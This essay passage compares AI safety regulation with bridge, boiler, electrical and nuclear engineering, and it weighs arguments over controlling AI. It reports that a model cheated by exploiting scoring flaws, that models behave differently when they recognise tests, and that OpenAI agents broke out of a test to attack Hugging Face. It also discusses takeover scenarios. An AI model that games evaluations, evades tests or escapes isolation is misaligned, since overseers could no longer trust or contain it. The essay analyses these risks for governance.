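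Self-driving cars are the paper's best recent example. Waymo expanded cautiously and now leads the industry, while Cruise moved faster, lost its licence after an accident and shut down. The paper attributes Waymo's success partly to safety. Four companies are too few to show this, but the explanation is plausible because a crash is visible and people know whose car it was. The paper acknowledges that social media went differently. Researchers still disagree about how much harm its recommendation software has done, so companies have had less reason to fix it.

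Narayanan and Kapoor think engineers can make AI safe by limiting what a model can do, without first achieving *alignment*, which means making models that always want what people want. Engineers can give a model access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs like the circuit breakers in a house. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without alignment does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthroughs. The Substack writer oliviahelens rejects that claim in *AI is Not Normal Technology* and considers technical progress on alignment urgent. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the claim about control, along with the claims that AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve.

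The Hugging Face break-in gives each side some support. OpenAI's failures of isolation and monitoring were ordinary engineering mistakes with ordinary remedies. But the agents looked for weaknesses and used them, which a faulty valve does not do.

The authors' confidence in control also depends on AI not becoming much better than well-equipped people at certain tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. This result weakens the prediction but does not quite refute it, because people often give to charity willingly.

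### What AI has borrowed from safety engineering

The international AI safety reports, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, have tracked attempts to apply older engineering methods to AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described experience with bridges, skyscrapers, aircraft and nuclear plants as useful. But it warned that the methods used for them were difficult to transfer to AI, and that nobody knew how to obtain numerical safety guarantees for general-purpose AI.

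By the following year, researchers had begun adapting safety cases and several kinds of hazard analysis for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no fully validated way to assess how likely or severe AI's harms were. It also criticised AI developers for mostly building a model first and then testing it, whereas safety engineers usually analyse what could go wrong before they finish a design. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that report, welcomed its attention to *system safety*, which studies equipment, people and organisations together, but criticised the report's executive summary for leaving the subject out.

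The 2026 edition lists many more borrowed methods, but Bengio and colleagues still found only limited evidence that AI risk management works in practice. This is partly because companies report few incidents, so outsiders cannot compare developers that use a method with those that do not.

A hazard and operability study starts from what each part is supposed to do, so it transfers easily to some parts of an AI system but not to others. Engineers can state the purpose of the equipment around an AI model, such as its network connections and monitoring. For an alarm, they can apply the guide word "no" and ask what happens when no alarm arrives. But the model itself consists of billions of numbers set automatically by training, and its developers cannot state the purpose of each one. The study can therefore examine the equipment around the model in detail, but it treats the model as a single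 part that might do almost anything.

### Can rules keep up?

The NFPA revises the National Electrical Code every three years. AI changes much more in that time, at least as measured by METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that a model completes about half the time. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the time horizon was doubling roughly every four months.

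At that rate, the length of the tasks models can complete would double nine times during one 36-month code cycle, growing by a factor of 2⁹, or 512. A committee that started work when models could complete one-hour tasks would publish its rules when they could complete 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work for a person. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's longer record, since 2019, suggests a doubling time of about seven months, which would mean growth by a factor of about 35 over three years. By comparison, locomotives on the Baltimore & Ohio became less than eight times as heavy in about sixty years.

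A 512-fold increase in capability would not necessarily make AI 512 times as dangerous. The time horizon is based largely on software tasks, and it does not measure what a model has access to, how often it does something harmful or how well other people have protected their systems. A model that translates menus may be no more dangerous after nine doublings, but other dangers could grow suddenly. If a cyberattack takes an expert 40 hours, a model with a one-hour horizon would almost never complete it. If the horizon doubled every four months, a model might succeed about half the time after 21 months. The danger from that attack would go from negligible to serious within one code cycle, unless the likely targets had improved their defences.

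Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulators should watch the rate at which people adopt AI, which is slower than the rate at which it improves. That is a good answer for hospitals but a weaker one for attackers, as they accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), because a criminal does not have to wait for an organisation to change its workflows. They also hold that AI's risks arise during deployment rather than development. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had used them for that kind of work.

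A rule can also cover machines that did not exist when it was written. The French boiler formula of 1828 set wall thickness according to pressure, so it applied to boilers with higher pressures than any then in use. Rules for AI could similarly require stronger isolation and closer monitoring as a model's capabilities increase. Developers' safety frameworks already try to do this in words, but a numerical formula would require knowing how much protection a given capability needs.

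### One model with many uses

A bridge designer knows roughly what will cross the bridge, whereas a single AI model may be used to write poems, screen job applicants and operate a company's computers. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 concludes that tests of a model cannot give reliable figures for its risk without strong assumptions about how people will use it. Those assumptions are hard to justify when the uses are so varied.

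Electricity has many uses too, but no single rule had to predict them all because buildings, products and utilities' networks have separate rules. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI rules divided similarly, mainly by sector, so that a medical regulator judges medical AI. A narrower use is also easier to test. "The model gives false information" is too vague to measure, but evaluators can check how often a model invents a polling station when a voter asks where to vote.

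Dividing rules by sector works less well for harm that people assemble from harmless pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who asks a model to write a persuasive email. The model has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, so they would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and web browsers. Sector rules also leave no obvious regulator for an agent that escapes from a developer's test and attacks any system it can reach.

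Because AI models are general-purpose, their faults also spread more widely. A badly designed hanger brought down the Bussey Bridge, but most other bridges did not contain that hanger. If thousands of companies build products on one AI model, they all get its faults at the same time. The developer can also correct those faults for everyone at once, although Bengio and colleagues note that fixing a model after deployment disrupts the businesses that depend on it.

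### A factor of safety without loads and strengths

A factor of safety for an AI system would compare load with strength, but nobody has agreed on how to measure either. METR's recent time horizon measurements show why time horizon would not work as a measure of load, even though a more capable model puts more strain on the safeguards around it.

In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust, and it had already called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

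Suppose, purely for illustration, that experts had tested a model's isolation and found that it would withstand any attack that took a skilled person up to 55 hours. Dividing 55 hours by each estimate gives very different factors of safety:

| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11 hours | 55 / 11 = 5 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Less than 55 / 270, or about 0.2 |

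The isolation has the same margin as the best nineteenth-century railway bridges if the lower estimate is right, but the model is at least five times too capable for it if the higher one is. To be sure of a factor of 5, the developer would need isolation that could withstand more than 5 × 270 = 1,350 hours of expert work, or nearly eight months full-time.

More careful measurement would not fully resolve this, because the two ways of scoring measure different things. A customer who wants a working program should count cheating as failure, while someone testing whether the model can get around a restriction has good reason to count it as success. Engineers testing a steel bar do not have this problem, since they agree on when it has broken. Even a perfectly measured time horizon would be only an average over many tasks, and the model might be unusually good at the one kind of attack that the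 isolation could not stop.

The French pressure test for boilers showed that a full theory is not always necessary. A developer could do something similar by hiring outside experts to try to break out of a model's test environment, and giving them more time, tools and information than the model would have. But the French test measured the right thing, because pressure was what burst the boilers, whereas human experts might try different methods from a model's. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no problems in this kind of test does not show that the risk is low.

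### Systems that behave differently in tests

A steel bar's strength doesn't depend on whether it is being tested, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The models sometimes behave differently in the two settings, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Tests can miss harmful behaviour if a model recognises them and behaves well. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, 3,000 test tasks should produce about three harmful actions, with only a 5% chance of seeing none. If it instead recognises 90% of the test tasks and always behaves well in those, the expected number falls to 0.3 and the chance of seeing none rises to 74%. The developer would need 30,000 test tasks to bring that chance back down to 5%. If the model recognised every test task, no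 number of them would reveal the problem.

Other products have behaved well only during tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had discovered the difference by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. Several AI developers already do the equivalent by monitoring models during real work. But Volkswagen's engineers programmed the test detection deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code. A model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably detect this by examining its parameters.

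Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", although an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception and add defences outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give a system more responsibility only after it has done well in less important jobs. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

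That process would catch a clumsy robot but might miss one that behaves well in small jobs and differently in large ones, because its record in the small jobs would be misleading. Monitoring real work could still catch it, provided people survive the first serious misbehaviour and can correct it.

### When nobody could learn from the failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that with AI, people may not get the chance to learn from a disaster. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into the time before a system could overpower humanity and the time after. Researchers can test their safety methods only on the weaker systems, they say, but the methods have to work the first time anyone relies on them with a stronger system, which will differ from those tested. If the methods fail then, nobody will survive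 to hold an inquiry. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair in flight. Engineers have lost probes despite years of careful testing.

The history of bridges partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Experience with heavier suspension bridges did not prepare engineers for Tacoma Narrows, but they could study the collapse and design a better bridge. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with an AI failure that would leave no one alive to learn from it.

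Their conclusion depends on whether a single AI system, or a group of them, could defeat every human defence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it. They think power, meaning the ability to change the world, is what matters, and that people can deny it to a system however capable it becomes. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true danger might be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact.

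The asteroid case shows how research can resolve uncertainty, but it does not show that speculative risks deserve little attention. Astronomers took the 2% chance of impact seriously enough to keep measuring, and they had years before the asteroid could hit. AI researchers have not agreed on a measurement that would resolve their uncertainty, and they do not know when they will need one. The AI Futures Project objects to giving speculative risks a lower priority.

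Smaller failures might provide enough warning. None of the 44 cases of misbehaviour by AI agents that METR has documented was an unrecoverable disaster. Investigators could use such cases to correct developers' methods before a system becomes powerful enough to cause one. Whether this works depends on how closely the small failures resemble the large one. The waves in the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge were a warning, but not of the twisting that destroyed it.

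Engineers can also estimate the risk of a disaster that a particular bridge has never had. The formula for ship collisions uses records of how often ships go off course and calculations of how hard they hit. Researchers have no comparable records or calculations for an AI system that could overpower humanity. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their argument applies only to failures that nobody can recover from. Companies and regulators could still learn from false medical advice or a break-in at another company, much as engineers learned from boiler failures.

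### Is nuclear power a better comparison?

Many writers on AI governance compare AI with nuclear technology rather than bridges. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison, many of them about weapons and treaties. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is easy to hide and comes largely from private companies.

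Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two things differ, because it can supply ideas or show why a policy that worked before would fail now. One work in the review looked at the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, and found that Soviet spies obtained its key ideas despite tight security. Its author concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because close competitors would leave them little time. Another work modelled competition between AI developers and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages them to deploy less mature systems sooner. The Paris gasometer rules raised a similar possibility.

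For accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a comparison with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe power stations, because an accident would mostly hurt the country that had it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. But fallout from Chernobyl crossed many borders, and OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website, so one developer's mistakes can also hurt other countries.

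In some ways, frontier AI is more like nuclear power than like bridges. A few organisations run the most dangerous equipment, serious accidents are rare, and the worst could harm people far away. American regulators must approve a reactor before it operates, so supporters of licensing for AI can point to a working example. But physicists could calculate how a chain reaction would behave before they built the first reactor in 1942, whereas AI developers have already built powerful models and still cannot predict in detail what the next one will be able to do.

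Each comparison is useful for a different part of the problem:

| Comparison | What it shares with AI | Main difference | What AI might borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | People built them before they had a theory | A bridge does not respond to a test | Independent checks and published investigations |
| Electricity | Many uses | Engineers can measure how hot a wire gets | Separate rules for products and their uses |
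| Chemical plants | Hazards come from combinations | Engineers know what each part is for | Hazard studies and control of changes |
| Nuclear power | Few operators, rare and serious accidents | The theory came first | Approval before operation |

A comparison is more useful when AI shares the feature that made the earlier measure work, even if the two technologies are otherwise very different. Controls on the spread of nuclear weapons worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be tracked. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent material, and that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. Governments can restrict exports of the chips that AI needs, but once a company has published a model, people can copy it without the chips used to train it.

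Approval before operation depends instead on regulators being able to find the operator and stop the equipment. A government could probably do that with the few companies that train frontier models in very large data centres. If rivals reach the same capabilities a few months later and publish their models, licensing the first company would delay the danger by those few months. Other organisations could use that time to strengthen their defences.
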